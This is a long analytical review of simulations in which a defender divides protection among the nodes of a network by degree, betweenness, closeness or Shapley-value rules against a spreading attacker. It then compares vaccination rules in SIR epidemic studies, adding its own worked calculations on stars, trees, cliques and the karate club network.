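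The winners also change with network size. On scale-free networks, the best rule switches from High Shapley degree at 80 nodes to Low Shapley degree at 1,000, and no other network type has the same clear winner at both sizes. It is therefore unclear which rule would suit a scale-free network of 300 nodes. The attack also differs between the two columns, but the 80-node ranking hardly depended on which of the two attacks the defender faced, so the attack type is unlikely to be the whole reason for the change.

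A defender can't learn from a ranking how much the choice of rule matters. Waniek and colleagues present the losses as coloured cells and bars, and describe the margin between leading rules in only one case. On large random graphs, the top four rules differ by less than one node in 1,000, which is too little to matter to a defender.

### How large can the margins be on a tree?

Trees allow an exact check, because capturing a node in a tree takes its degree plus its resource whatever the order of attack. The calculations here and in the rest of the section are new and follow from the game's formulas; they are not from Waniek and colleagues.

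Suppose the attacker ends up with k nodes, and b links lead from them to nodes that are still free. The degrees of the captured nodes then add up to 2(k − 1) + b. With ten units of resource per node, the total time for the attack is approximately

$$\text{Equality: } 12k \qquad \text{Uniform: } 12k-2+b \qquad \text{High degree: } 12k-12+6b$$

With 80 nodes and a time limit of 80, the best attack takes six nodes under both Equality and Uniform. Under High degree it also takes six, or seven if the tree has a branch of exactly seven nodes joined to the rest by a single link, as most random trees of this size do. Under High Shapley degree it takes six on nearly every tree, because the Shapley degrees in a connected group of nodes add up to roughly the number of nodes in the group.

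So the reported lead of High Shapley degree on small trees can hardly be more than a tie with two rules that use no centrality score. If the simulations counted time only after the seed node had fallen, as the published algorithm does, High Shapley degree would still not lead, because it would typically lose eight nodes while Uniform and Equality would lose seven.

With 1,000 nodes, the best attack captures 83 nodes under Equality, Uniform and High degree. High degree still performed best in the simulations, probably because of the 6b in its formula, which reduces the number of nodes captured for every link the attacker leaves open. An attack that ends with 30 open links captures 80 nodes under Uniform but only 69 under High degree. The optimal attack avoids this reduction by choosing a part of the tree that only one or two links connect to the rest, whereas the simulated attacker follows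 heuristics that don't involve planning that far ahead.

Weak attacks therefore probably explain why the high-degree rule wins on large trees. Waniek and colleagues could have tested this with their own fast algorithm for trees.

### Hubs and clusters

High degree is better suited to preferential-attachment networks because of their hubs. Waniek and colleagues attribute its success at 1,000 nodes to the growth of these hubs, since larger hubs give the attacker access to more of the network. The time limit adds to this effect. Under the Uniform rule, capturing a hub with 27 links through one captured neighbour takes 37 units of time, nearly half of the 80 available. Capturing a hub with 95 links takes 105 units, but this is only about a tenth of the 1,000 available in the larger network. The attacker therefore gains more access for a smaller share of its time unless the defender protects the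 hub, and High degree raises the hub's capture time to about 250 units. In the scale-free networks, the cap keeps hubs small at any network size, which is consistent with High degree not winning there.

Hubs also help explain why Uniform usually does considerably better than Equality. On a random graph with an average of ten links per node, an attacker under Equality needs 20 units of time to capture its first node, whether that node has 5 links or 15. Under Uniform, it needs 15 units for the node with 5 links and 25 for the node with 15. Equality removes the natural protection of well-connected nodes, so the attacker needs no extra time to capture a node that opens up three times as many neighbours. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the time limit also matters. The first capture under Equality uses a quarter of the available time on a small random graph but only 2 per cent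 on a large one, where delaying it can't achieve much.

Low betweenness did surprisingly well, and beat High betweenness in every case at 80 nodes. Waniek and colleagues point out that nodes with low betweenness aren't only at the edge of a network. Members of a tightly knit group also score low, because their neighbours are linked directly to one another rather than only through them. Such groups are attractive targets for the attacker, since each capture makes the next one quicker.

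The same effect probably explains why small worlds were the easiest networks to attack. At 1,000 nodes, even the best defence of a small world lost more nodes than the worst defence of any other type of network. Waniek and colleagues attribute this to short distances, which let an attacker quickly reach less protected areas. But a random graph with the same number of links has distances at least as short, and random graphs were much harder to attack.

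A node's neighbours are linked to one another more often in the small worlds than in the random graphs. In the ring before any links move, with the budget divided equally, an attacker who works along the ring soon finds that each new target has five captured neighbours, so each capture takes 20/5 = 4 units of time. In 1,000 units, the attacker captures 239 nodes. In a random graph of the same size, two neighbours of a node are linked only 1 per cent of the time. Most early captures therefore rely on a single captured neighbour and take about 20 units, and at that rate the attacker would capture only about 50 nodes in total. A careful attacker can do better by picking nodes with few links or with two captured neighbours, but a large gap is likely to remain.

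### The poor result for High Shapley betweenness

High Shapley betweenness was the worst of the six Shapley rules in every case at 80 nodes. Waniek and colleagues compare it to High betweenness, which also did badly. If the two rules produce similar budgets, they do badly because they put most of the resource on nodes in the middle of many shortest paths. This leaves the other nodes easy to capture, and an attacker who steers the spread takes those.

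It isn't clear that the two budgets have to be similar, though. The Shapley betweenness scores add up to zero and some are negative, so the High rule's formula doesn't work with them as they stand. Waniek and colleagues must have adjusted the scores, but they don't describe how.

The adjustment can matter more than the measure. In the star with ten nodes and a budget of 100, raising all the scores equally until the lowest is zero gives the centre all 100 units, as High betweenness does. Adding 36, the number of pairs of leaves, to every score instead gives the centre 13.3 units and each leaf 9.6. A rule that divides the budget this evenly should perform much like Uniform, which did well. The poor result suggests that the simulations used an adjustment that divided the budget far less evenly.

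The Low versions of both betweenness measures have a similar problem. More than a third of the nodes in a random tree are leaves, which have a betweenness of zero, and zero has no inverse. So the good results for Low betweenness may also depend on an adjustment that a reader can't reconstruct.

### Synergy or nearly equal division?

Waniek and colleagues take the good results of the Shapley rules as a sign that synergy between nodes matters in planning a defence. Szczepański illustrates such synergy with two nodes that each control 26 shortest paths but together control only 28, because most of the paths run through both. Ordinary betweenness counts the shared paths in full for each node, whereas the Shapley value divides the credit between them.

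This correction might well improve a defence, but the simulations don't isolate its effect. Shapley betweenness makes this correction, yet its two rules were the weakest of the Shapley group. Something else about Shapley degree and Shapley closeness may explain their success.

One candidate is that their scores are often nearly flat. If so, the High and Low versions of a measure are both close to the Uniform rule, and both inherit its good performance. This is an inference, and Waniek and colleagues don't discuss it, but several of their results point that way:

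- High and Low Shapley closeness were both usually among the best rules at 80 nodes, although one is supposed to be the reverse of the other.
- High and Low ordinary closeness usually performed alike as well.
- Uniform and Low Shapley closeness were next to each other in the overall ranking at 80 nodes, and swapped places when the best heuristic replaced the optimal attack.
- Random and Low degree, which divide the budget unevenly, did worse than most rules.

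The closeness rules divide defences almost equally on small random graphs. In a random graph of 80 nodes with an average of ten links each, nearly every node is within three links of every other, so both Shapley closeness rules give every node about ten units. Ordinary closeness is not much more uneven. High closeness gives about 9 units to a node with 5 links and about 11 to a node with 15, and Low closeness does the reverse. Low closeness therefore succeeds on these graphs with an allocation that differs from equal division by roughly 10 per cent at most nodes.

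Shapley degree is different. The table gives the average resource for a poorly connected and a well-connected node in large networks, where the average over all nodes is 10.

| Rule | Random graph: 5 links, 15 links | Scale-free: 2 links, 10 links | Tree: 1 link, 4 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree | 5, 15 | 7, 36 | 5, 20 |
| High Shapley degree | 6, 14 | 8, 26 | 8, 16 |
| Uniform | 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
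| Equality | 15, 5 | 11, 3 | 11, 8 |
| Low Shapley degree | 15, 7 | 11, 4 | 12, 6 |
| Low degree | 18, 6 | 12, 2 | 16, 4 |

High Shapley degree spreads the budget more evenly than High degree on all three types of network, but does not divide it equally. On average, its allocation resembles a blend of High degree and Uniform, with High degree making up roughly 80 per cent of the blend on random graphs, 60 per cent on scale-free networks and 55 per cent on trees. A defender could get a similar allocation by mixing those two simpler rules, without calculating a Shapley value.

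On small worlds, even the degree rules spread defence fairly evenly. Most nodes have between eight and twelve links, so High degree and Low degree both give a typical node within about 20 per cent of an equal share. This may be why Low degree, a weak rule in most settings, is among the best rules on small worlds with 80 nodes.

Flatness can't explain every rule's success. The low-betweenness rule is one of the two best on small random graphs, yet it allocates resource very unevenly, even where no score is zero. In a random graph, a node's betweenness grows roughly with the number of pairs among its neighbours, which is 10 for a node with 5 links and 105 for a node with 15. The rule therefore gives the node with 5 links roughly ten times as much resource as the node with 15. The high-degree rule is also uneven, and it does best on large preferential-attachment networks, where the hubs justify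 an uneven allocation.

The most interesting exception is that Low Shapley degree succeeds on large scale-free networks. Judged by degree alone, it is almost the same as the Equality rule, since both give about 11 units to a node with 2 links and only 3 or 4 to a node with 10. If Equality fails because it makes hubs too easy to capture, Low Shapley degree should fail for the same reason.

Equality and Low Shapley degree differ in how they treat nodes of the same degree. For example, one node with 2 links might sit between two nodes with 10 links, and another between two nodes with 2 links. Equality gives both the same amount, but Low Shapley degree gives nearly twice as much to the node beside the hubs. It gives the hubs little defence and protects the small nodes that lead to them. Perhaps this is an advantage of using the Shapley value, since a rule based on degree alone can't distinguish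 the two nodes. It would also explain why Low Shapley degree could perform best on a network where its allocation is so similar to Equality's.

Further simulations could settle the question fairly easily if they reported both the number of nodes lost and how uneven each allocation is, for instance as the standard deviation of the resource per node divided by its average. If equally uneven allocations lose about the same number of nodes whichever measure they use, flatness is the better explanation. The simulations should also compare the blend of High degree and Uniform directly with High Shapley degree.

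A separate test could check whether the scores of nodes beside the hubs improve the defence. The defender computes the Shapley scores as usual, then shuffles them among nodes of the same degree. The budget stays as uneven as before and as closely related to degree, but it no longer reflects a node's particular neighbours. If the network loses no more nodes after the shuffle, the Shapley value adds nothing to degree as a guide to defence.

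## Further simulations: real social networks and changed assumptions

The main simulations used randomly generated networks and one set of rules for the attack. Waniek and colleagues also tried their fifteen defence rules on four real social networks, then changed the assumptions one at a time.

### Four real networks

The karate club is a network of people who took karate classes at an American university. The other three networks are fragments of Facebook.

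| Network | Nodes | Links | Average links per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karate club | 34 | 78 | 4.6 |
| Facebook, small | 61 | 272 | 8.9 |
| Facebook, medium | 333 | 2,523 | 15.2 |
| Facebook, large | 786 | 14,027 | 35.7 |

The budget was again ten units of resource per node, and the time limit equalled the number of nodes. Random, Low degree, High betweenness and High Shapley betweenness were among the worst rules, as on the random networks. Waniek and colleagues name no best rule overall in their discussion. They praise only Equality, which did well where the attacker could capture only a few nodes.

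The karate club network is small enough to check this by hand. The figures below are new calculations from the game's formulas, assuming a budget of 340 and the best possible attack.

| Rule | Nodes lost by T = 34 |
|---|---|
| Equality | 2 |
| Uniform | 3 |
| High degree | 3 |
| High Shapley degree | 3 |
| Low degree | 4 |
| High betweenness | at least 6 |

Under Equality, capturing the first member takes 14.5 units of time, or longer if the attacker starts with one of the two best-connected members. The attacker holds two members by time 29 and can't capture a third before time 36, even one who is friends with both. Under Uniform, the attacker can start with a member whose only two friends know each other. The three captures take 12, 14 and 7 units, so the last finishes at time 33.

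With one less unit of time, Uniform would have tied with Equality. Small accidents like this mostly average out over 100 random networks, but on a single network they decide the ranking. For this reason, Waniek and colleagues saw some results jump sharply, such as the result against the Low Shapley degree rule on the large Facebook fragment when the attacker mixed 20 per cent Greedy moves with 80 per cent Majority moves. One early choice can take an attack into a tightly knit group, where every later capture is quick. A real defender protects only one network, so it makes sense to simulate attacks on that network instead of relying on a ranking averaged over many others.

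For almost every rule, the share of nodes lost grew with the size of the network. This is partly because larger networks had a longer time limit, so the slow early captures used up a smaller share of it. But the larger networks are also much denser, and the budget doesn't grow with the number of links. Once the attacker holds all the neighbours of an average node with ten units of resource, capturing that node takes 3.2 units of time in the karate club but only 1.3 in the large Facebook fragment. Four networks are too few to separate the effect of size from that of density.

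Waniek and colleagues could compute the optimal attack only for the two smaller networks, and used heuristic attacks on the others. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) studies a related game, in which an attacker who fails to get past one security control can switch to another, and warns that assuming a heuristic attacker can lead to large losses for either side. In Waniek and colleagues' simulations, a better attack would only raise the losses on the larger networks, so the trend with size would remain, but the ranking of the rules might change.

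### Optimising the defence of six nodes

The mixed-integer program finds the best defence against a given list of attacks. To avoid choosing the list arbitrarily, Waniek and colleagues let the attacker use any possible sequence, which limited them to networks of six nodes with an average of two links each. Across 100 such networks of each type, the program did considerably better than most of the rules, though the centrality rules performed almost as well.

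The program has an advantage because it is given every attack and can put resource exactly where it delays the most damaging ones. The centrality rules may come close to its results because six nodes offer few different positions. There are also only seven possible results, from zero losses to six, so quite different allocations often tie. Waniek and colleagues suggest that centrality may nearly capture the problem on very small, simple networks. They rightly don't extend this to larger ones, since on the ten-node wheel the High betweenness rule loses eight nodes by time 40, while Uniform loses three.

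It's unclear how hard this test was, because the description gives no separate budget or time limit. The main simulations' settings would be 60 units of resource and 6 units of time. Equal division would then save all six nodes, since each would take at least ten units of time to capture, and no program could do better. The experiment presumably used a smaller budget or a longer time limit.

### Two or three seed nodes

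A recruiter might approach several strangers in different places instead of working outwards from one. Waniek and colleagues simulated this on networks of 80 nodes by making the attacker start from one, two or three seed nodes. Capturing each seed took its full degree plus its resource, with no reduction for neighbours already captured.

Adding seeds usually increased captures, except on random graphs, but the effect was small. On average, a second seed changed the share of nodes captured by less than 0.01, which is less than one node in 80. Rules that did well against one seed tended to do well against two or three.

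The small effect follows from the capture formula. A second seed takes exactly as long to capture as the same node would with one captured neighbour. The attacker can choose any location for the seed, but gives up the chance to capture a node with two or three captured neighbours, which would take only half or a third as long. Areas of a random graph are much alike, so a new location offers little gain.

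The result would probably not hold for an attacker with unlimited seeds. On the ten-node star with a budget of 100, a defender who puts everything on the centre loses only one node by time 40, because the attacker can't move from one leaf to another. If every leaf can be a seed, the attacker takes all nine leaves in nine units of time and the centre about 12 units later. Under the Uniform rule, the same attacker has only four nodes by time 40. A defence that works by blocking routes is therefore risky against an attack that reaches everyone at once, such as a mass email, and three seeds are too few to show this.

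### Moving resources after each attack

In another experiment, the same attacker and defender played repeatedly on the same network. The attacker used the optimal attack every time. After each round, the defender multiplied the resource on every captured node by a random number between 1 and 2, then scaled all the amounts back to fit the budget.

Initially weak defences improved and initially strong ones got worse. In most cases, almost all of them ended up losing a similar number of nodes.

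When a defence is weak, the defender can learn from an attack which nodes are far too exposed. A good defence has few such nodes, so reinforcing the last target mainly takes resource from the next one. Suppose the defender of a ten-node clique divides 100 units equally and the time limit is 37.5. The attacker captures one node at time 19 and would need until time 38 to capture a second. The defender then multiplies the captured node's resource by 1.5 and rescales to keep the total at 100, which leaves the other nine nodes with 9.5 units each instead of 10. In the next round, the attacker ignores the reinforced node and captures two others by time 37.05.

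Waniek and colleagues take the similar final results as a sign that play reaches an equilibrium. That seems doubtful, because the best starting defences lost fewer nodes in the first round than later, so the defender could still have gained by changing strategy. The update also never gives resources to a node that starts with none, however often that node falls, because it multiplies the existing amount.

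A defender should therefore shift resources after an attack only if the original allocation was poor. A more careful method would recompute the best attack after each proposed change and keep the change only if the losses fall.

### Harder and easier captures

In the standard game, doubling the number of captured neighbours halves the time needed for the next node. Waniek and colleagues varied this by raising every capture time to a power α:

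$$\tau(v)=\left(\frac{d(v)+\phi(v)}{q(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Further simulations on networks of 80 nodes compared α = 0.8 and α = 1.25 with the standard value of 1. The lower value changed little. At the higher value, Equality became one of the best rules, although it had not been particularly successful before.

The exponent was meant to adjust how much captured neighbours matter, but it also changes the length of the whole attack. Nearly every capture takes more than one unit of time, so raising capture times to the power 1.25 lengthens them, while the time limit stays at 80. On a random graph with ten links per node, the first capture under Equality takes 42 units instead of 20. A second would take another 42, so the attacker captures only one node before time runs out. Under Uniform, the attacker can capture two neighbouring nodes with seven links each in a total of 69 units.

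This is the same effect as in the karate club. The table shows the time to first capture under Equality as a share of the time limit.

| Setting | First capture | Time limit | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 nodes | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Random graph, 80 nodes, α = 0.8 | 11 | 80 | 14% |
| Random graph, 80 nodes | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| Karate club | 14.5 | 34 | 43% |
| Random graph, 80 nodes, α = 1.25 | 42 | 80 | 53% |

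Equality does well in the last two rows, where the attacker has time for only one or two captures. A defender can work out this share from the list of degrees and an estimate of the time limit. Equality is a strong candidate if the share is close to a half or more, but the evidence favours other rules if it is a quarter or less. There are too few cases to locate the boundary more exactly.

Small worlds, the easiest networks to attack in the main experiment, also became more resilient at α = 1.25. Waniek and colleagues explain that a higher exponent puts more pressure on the attacker to choose nodes with many captured neighbours, so quick access to the whole network matters less. But a bigger discount for captured neighbours ought to help the attacker in small worlds, because many nodes there have neighbours that are linked to each other.

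A more likely reason is that the attacker no longer has time to benefit from the discount. With ten units of resource on each node, the first capture takes 42 units if the node has ten links but only 22 if it has two. Nearly all nodes in a small-world network have between eight and twelve links, whereas trees and scale-free networks have many nodes with only one or two.

### Assumptions that remain untested

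All these experiments treat every node as equally valuable. In a real network, some nodes matter more than others. A hospital's patient database, for example, matters more than its printer, and an attacker would rather compromise the database than several printers. Botteghi and colleagues allow unequal values, but only for attacks that spread at random. In *Secure and efficient networks*, Stupak (2023) gives the nodes different values in a game where the defender also designs the network. A star with a protected centre is the most secure design, but in most circumstances another design has a higher payoff because the defender also cares about efficiency.

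The Shapley degree is easy to adapt. If covering node w is worth z(w) instead of 1, the credit for w is simply z(w) times as large:

$$\psi(v)=\frac{z(v)}{1+d(v)}+\sum_{w\in N(v)}\frac{z(w)}{1+d(w)}$$

Suppose that on the path a–b–c, node a is worth 4 and the other two nodes are worth 1 each. The scores of a, b and c are then 2.33, 2.83 and 0.83, so a High rule gives b more resource than a. This makes sense if harm can only reach a through b, but an attacker who chooses the seed node can start at a.

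*An Edge-Based Shapley Value for Supply Chain Network Analysis* (2025) offers some evidence that value-based Shapley scores pick out important nodes. Removing the three top-scoring nodes together destroyed 93.4 per cent of the supply value on average, compared with 88.1 per cent for degree and 84.5 per cent for betweenness. However, the study did not test defending the nodes against an attacker who could respond.

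The simulations also assume that the defender has a complete map of the network. An unrecorded link changes the Shapley degree of only the two nodes it joins and their neighbours, so the allocation stays much the same. But losses may change noticeably, because the link can give the attacker a way round a protected node. Simulations could test this by hiding a tenth of the links when the defender computes the scores and restoring them for the attack.

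Finally, the attacker always sees the whole allocation. An attacker who sees only part of it may run into heavily protected nodes by mistake, much as one using the Majority heuristic does by ignoring resources. High betweenness did very well against Majority on the large networks, so it might also be a good rule against such an attacker.

### Replications, human players and use in practice

A brief literature search, which did not cover news reports or private use, found no replication of these simulations by another group and no deployed defence based on the Shapley value, though either may exist. The closest later work it found, *Centrality-Based Security Allocation in Networked Control Systems* (2026), uses degree, betweenness and closeness centrality to help a defender protect a control system from an attacker who tries to stay undetected.

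*Security Diffusion Games*, an earlier version of Waniek and colleagues' paper, included no Shapley rules. It concluded that the defender does best with a centrality measure on heterogeneous networks and with equal division on more homogeneous ones. Adding the Shapley rules changed the main conclusion, but equal division remained relatively effective in the later version.

Many people also choose equal division on their own. In *Network defense and behavioral biases*, Woods, Abdallah and colleagues (2021) ran a laboratory game in which players divided a security budget among the links of a network to keep an attacker from reaching one critical node. A computer played the attacker, saw the allocation and took the weakest path. Many players tended to spread the budget evenly. Others preferred to stop the attack early or late on its path, although the location did not affect their payoff.

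Spreading defences evenly can work badly when there is a bottleneck. In one of the networks that Woods and colleagues analyse, two paths share one link and have two further links each. The player has 24 units to allocate, and x units on a link stop the attack there with probability 1 − e^(−x/18.2). By that formula, putting all the units on the shared link stops the attack 73 per cent of the time, while dividing them equally among the links stops it 55 per cent of the time. This result doesn't count against the Uniform rule in general, because the attacker here needs to reach one particular node, which isn't the case in the security diffusion game.

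The experiment studied human biases and did not compare centrality rules. It is relevant to whether anyone would use such rules, since Woods and colleagues note that human managers still make most decisions about infrastructure security, and cite evidence that security experts often rely on their own judgement even when more accurate algorithmic advice is available.

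## Simulations of vaccination: protecting nodes against random spread

Vaccination studies usually treat a protected node as fully immune, whereas protection in the security diffusion game only slows the attacker down. An immune node can neither catch the disease nor pass it on, so the simulation deletes it from the network. The defender has a fixed number of doses and can't split them. The outbreak starts at a random point and crosses links at random, with no time limit.

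To allocate vaccine doses, a defender only needs to rank the nodes. A nearly flat score can still rank them clearly, so flatness matters much less here than when dividing a budget, where the score sets each node's share.

Most of these studies use the SIR model, named after its three states: susceptible, infected and recovered. At each step, an infected node infects each susceptible neighbour with one fixed probability and recovers with another. A recovered node can't catch the disease again. The studies then compare vaccination rules by three outcomes:

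- Total infected is the number of nodes that have had the disease by the end.
- Peak infected is the largest number infected at the same time, which matters most to hospitals.
- The largest connected component is the biggest group of unprotected nodes that are still connected to one another. It sets an upper limit on an outbreak from a single starting node.

### A score that discounts shared neighbours

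Saxena, Doja and Ahmad (2019), in *Group based Centrality for Immunization of Complex Networks*, directly tested a Shapley-based measure for vaccination. The groups in the title are coalitions, not communities within the network. They reason that immunising a node should cut routes between other nodes. A link counts for less if the two people it joins have many friends in common, because a disease can easily pass between them through those friends.

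Take a link between u and v, and let K be the number of neighbours they share. In a random order of arrival, u gets credit for the link if u arrives first, v arrives second, and all the shared neighbours come later. The chance that u is first among these K + 2 nodes is 1/(K + 2), and the chance that v is then next is 1/(K + 1). A node's score adds up these chances over its links:

$$\psi(u)=\sum_{v\in N(u)}\frac{1}{(K_{uv}+1)(K_{uv}+2)}$$

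A link adds 1/2 to the score of each node it connects if the two nodes share no neighbours, 1/6 if they share one, and 1/90 if they share eight. In a network without triangles, every node's score is half its degree, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by degree.

The discount makes a large difference at bridges. In the earlier network of three cliques of ten, joined in a row by two links, this formula gives a bridge node a score of 0.6 and any other node 0.1. A High rule would give the four bridge nodes 48 per cent of the budget, close to the 53 per cent under the low-budget formula of Botteghi and colleagues and far above the 14.4 per cent under High Shapley degree. On the ten-node wheel, the centre's share would be 17 per cent instead of 23.5, also closer to the low-budget formula's 10 per cent. So a Shapley-based score can find bridges if the payoff depends on alternative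 routes. This payoff accounts only for detours of two links, so in a ring of four nodes each link still gets the full 1/2, although there is another way round.

Saxena and colleagues don't write out a characteristic function for their score. In one game that fits their rule, a coalition's worth is the number of links inside it whose two ends share no neighbour in the coalition. A node can also lower a coalition's worth by completing a triangle. Their score leaves out these losses, so it is only the positive part of a Shapley value, though it may still be a good guide to vaccination. In a network of three nodes that are all linked to each other, each node's Shapley value is 0, because a node adds 1 when it joins second and subtracts 1 when it joins third. Their score for each node is 1/3.

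### Results on four networks

To compare vaccination rules, the simulations removed nodes in each rule's order of priority and recorded the size of the largest connected component after each removal, as a share of the original network. Robustness is the average of these shares, and a lower value means a better rule. In a star of five nodes, removing the centre first gives a robustness of 0.16, and removing it last gives 0.40.

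| Network | Nodes | Clustering | Degree | Betweenness | Saxena and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet routing (AS) | 6,476 | 0.252 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.062 |
| Email | 32,430 | 0.114 | 0.143 | 0.157 | 0.130 |
| Internet hosts | 40,164 | 0.205 | 0.126 | 0.131 | 0.103 |
| Douban (social network) | 154,908 | 0.016 | 0.226 | 0.243 | 0.184 |

The new score beat degree by 9 per cent on the email network and by about 18 per cent on the internet hosts and Douban networks. Degree did slightly better on the routing network. Two other measures, eigenvector centrality and coreness, did worse than both the new score and degree on every network. In SIR simulations on the same networks, choosing which nodes to immunise by the new score also stopped the spread with fewer immune nodes.

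The Douban figures may be unreliable. Saxena and colleagues report that both their score and degree destroyed the largest component after removing about 12 per cent of the nodes. If so, its average size over the whole removal could hardly exceed 0.12, but the table has 0.184 and 0.226.

### Is the Shapley value responsible?

The grouping can't be a separate cause of the advantage, because the groups are just the coalitions over which the Shapley value averages. The selection procedure is more likely to be one. The program recalculates scores as it removes nodes, and it avoids choosing a neighbour of a node it has already chosen. But the rival measures were given the same two benefits, so these can't explain the whole lead unless the details differed, which they may have. The rivals' scores were updated after every 5 per cent of nodes, while the new score is described only as being recalculated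 after the top k nodes are removed.

The remaining explanation is the discount for shared neighbours, which is plausible but doesn't fit the results very well. In a network with few triangles, the new score should rank nodes much as degree does. But the new score's lead over degree is as large in Douban, which has by far the lowest clustering, as in any other network, and it has no lead in the network with the highest clustering.

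Even if the discount is the cause, a defender could apply it without the Shapley value, for instance by counting only links whose ends share no neighbours. *State-based targeted vaccination* includes among its benchmarks the related rule of picking a random person and then vaccinating the neighbour who has the most contacts that the first person lacks. The experiment's rivals included neither a simple discount of this kind nor the Shapley degree, so the experiment supports looking at shared neighbours more than it supports averaging over coalitions.

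### The best rule depends on the number of doses

Sartori, Turchetto and colleagues (2022) did not include a Shapley measure in *A comparison of node vaccination strategies to halt SIR epidemic spreading*, but their experiment is more informative about the order of vaccination. They compared seven rules on twelve real networks of 43 to 1,100 nodes, including hospital contacts, emails and Beijing's roads. For each setting they simulated 1,000 outbreaks, using infection and recovery rates from the first months of COVID-19 in Italy.

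When the nodes were ranked only once, PageRank and betweenness did best on average. PageRank divides each node's score among its neighbours, so a node receives a larger share from a neighbour with few links. The Shapley degree also gives more credit for such neighbours. PageRank was consistently better than plain degree at breaking up the networks, which is indirect evidence that this kind of credit helps in vaccination.

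Sartori and colleagues then recalculated the scores each time another 0.5 per cent of nodes had been vaccinated. Betweenness became the best rule when there were doses for less than 45 per cent of the population, closeness was better between 45 and 70 per cent, and the two were similar above that. One likely reason is that bridges matter most while the network still holds together, and few remain once the first doses have broken it up.

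Which centrality measure works best can also depend on the outcome. When the Beijing roads were ranked only once, PageRank shrank the largest component most and gave the fewest total infections, but degree gave a lower infection peak.

### What recalculation adds

Recalculating improved the results by up to 80 per cent according to the abstract, or 75 per cent according to the introduction, but the gain was usually smaller. If we compare the best rules with and without recalculation on each network, and average over all vaccination levels, recalculation reduced total infections by between zero and about a half, with a median of about a fifth. Keeping infections below 10 per cent of the population also took about 20 per cent fewer doses with recalculation.

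Recalculating betweenness after each dose helps because immunising one node can lower the betweenness of another. Suppose four cliques of ten nodes form a row, with one link between each clique and the next. The two ends of the middle link have the highest betweenness, each lying on the shortest paths between 380 pairs of other nodes. Immunising one of them cuts the link, and the betweenness of the other drops to zero. A defender who uses the original ranking still gives the other node the second dose, while one who recalculates moves on to another link.

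The table gives the average number of infections if the outbreak starts at a random node and reaches every node it can. These calculations are new, as are the later ones for the same network.

| Doses | Betweenness, ranked once | Betweenness, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 18.1 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 13.1 | 8.6 |

A Shapley ranking calculated once can't solve this problem, although the overlap is the same kind as in the two-hospital example, where the Shapley value is supposed to help. The two ends of the middle link have identical roles, so by one of Shapley's conditions they must have the same score. The Shapley value lowers a node's score for its average overlap with all possible coalitions, while recalculation accounts for the nodes the defender has actually chosen.

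Recalculation can also capture joint effects. In the earlier vaccination example, once one of the three connecting nodes is immune, all paths between the two halves must pass through the other two, so their betweenness rises and they move up the ranking. Sartori and colleagues found that measures based on distant parts of the network, such as closeness, gained most from recalculation. Degree changes only for the neighbours of an immunised node, so there is less to update.

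*Past-aware game-theoretic centrality* (Zigliotto, 2025) combines the two ideas. It includes the already chosen nodes in every coalition and averages only over the ways of filling the remaining places. With ten places to fill, the method guarantees at least 53 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 65 per cent for always adding the node with the largest immediate gain. Both guarantees require that a node never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Vaccination can break that condition, since the last of the three connecting nodes is worth far more than the first. Zigliotto applies the method to placing facilities and spreading influence, not to vaccination.

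### Vaccinating without a map

All these rankings need a map of the network, which costs money to make. Holme and Litvak (2016), in *Cost-efficient vaccination protocols for network epidemiology*, counted the cases each vaccination rule prevented and subtracted the cost of the doses and of asking people about their contacts. Using a complete map to vaccinate the people with the most contacts was never the most cost-efficient rule, because the extra cases it prevented didn't justify the cost of the map.

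Acquaintance vaccination, which Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed in 2003, was the best rule when doses were expensive and asking people about their contacts was cheap. It picks people at random, asks each to name a contact, and vaccinates the contact. People with many contacts are more likely to be named, so the rule tends to reach hubs without identifying them first.

A slight change turns this into a rule based on the Shapley degree. We pick a person w at random, then pick at random from w and all of w's neighbours. Each of them has a 1/(1 + d(w)) chance of being picked, which equals the credit that the Shapley degree gives for covering w. The probability of picking any node v is therefore its Shapley degree divided by n. A health service could offer doses roughly in proportion to Shapley degree just by asking people for names.

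Holme and Litvak don't discuss this connection, and their results support the modified rule only indirectly. Ordinary acquaintance vaccination never gives the dose to the person first chosen, so it favours hubs more strongly than the modified rule does. On a star of ten nodes, the first dose goes to the centre 90 per cent of the time under ordinary acquaintance vaccination and 46 per cent under the modified rule.

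A score designed to find influential people, like the Shapley degree, won't necessarily find the best people to immunise. *A unified framework for identifying influential nodes in hypergraphs* (2025) studied networks in which one link can join more than two nodes. Simple versions of degree, closeness and betweenness did well at choosing nodes to immunise, although they did less well at finding spreaders.

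### When the choice of rule matters

The best choice also depends on how contagious the disease is. *Simulating targeted vaccination strategies with network-based and agent-based models* (Al-Amery, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 simulation studies from 2018 to 2025. It reports that vaccinating people with many contacts is more effective when the disease has a low reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

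A similar pattern appears when health services vaccinate whole regions. They can protect the regions that the outbreak is most likely to reach next, or those most central to the travel network. In simulations of outbreaks that spread by travel, protecting the regions at risk tends to work better if the disease spreads slowly or doses are plentiful, because the doses can then contain the outbreak near its source. Protecting central regions tends to work better if the disease spreads fast or doses are scarce, but only if the network has a bottleneck, because when several weak routes connect two clusters, closing one leaves the others open.

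Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared the epidemics that result from different ways of allocating vaccine. In some conditions, vaccination greatly reduced the epidemic, but many allocations worked almost equally well. A more complicated ranking would be hard to justify in such conditions, especially if people find it unfair or difficult to understand.

None of this settles how well Shapley measures work for vaccination. The discussion in Al-Amery and colleagues' review covers degree, betweenness, PageRank and closeness, but no Shapley-based measure. A brief search found no vaccination comparison from 2025 or 2026 that includes a Shapley-based measure, though such a comparison may exist.

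### Why steered attacks gave different results

The vaccination results differ most from the steered-attack simulations on betweenness. Betweenness with recalculation was the best vaccination rule overall, while High betweenness was among the weaker defences against most steered attacks. The results for the four cliques in a row suggest that the full immunity of vaccinated nodes explains more of this difference than the fact that a steered attacker goes round protected nodes and a virus doesn't.

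If the defender immunises one end of each of the three links, a random outbreak infects 8.6 nodes on average. Even an attacker who picks the starting node can infect only ten, because no route leads past the immune nodes. If the defender immunises three ordinary members instead, a random outbreak infects 34.2 nodes on average.

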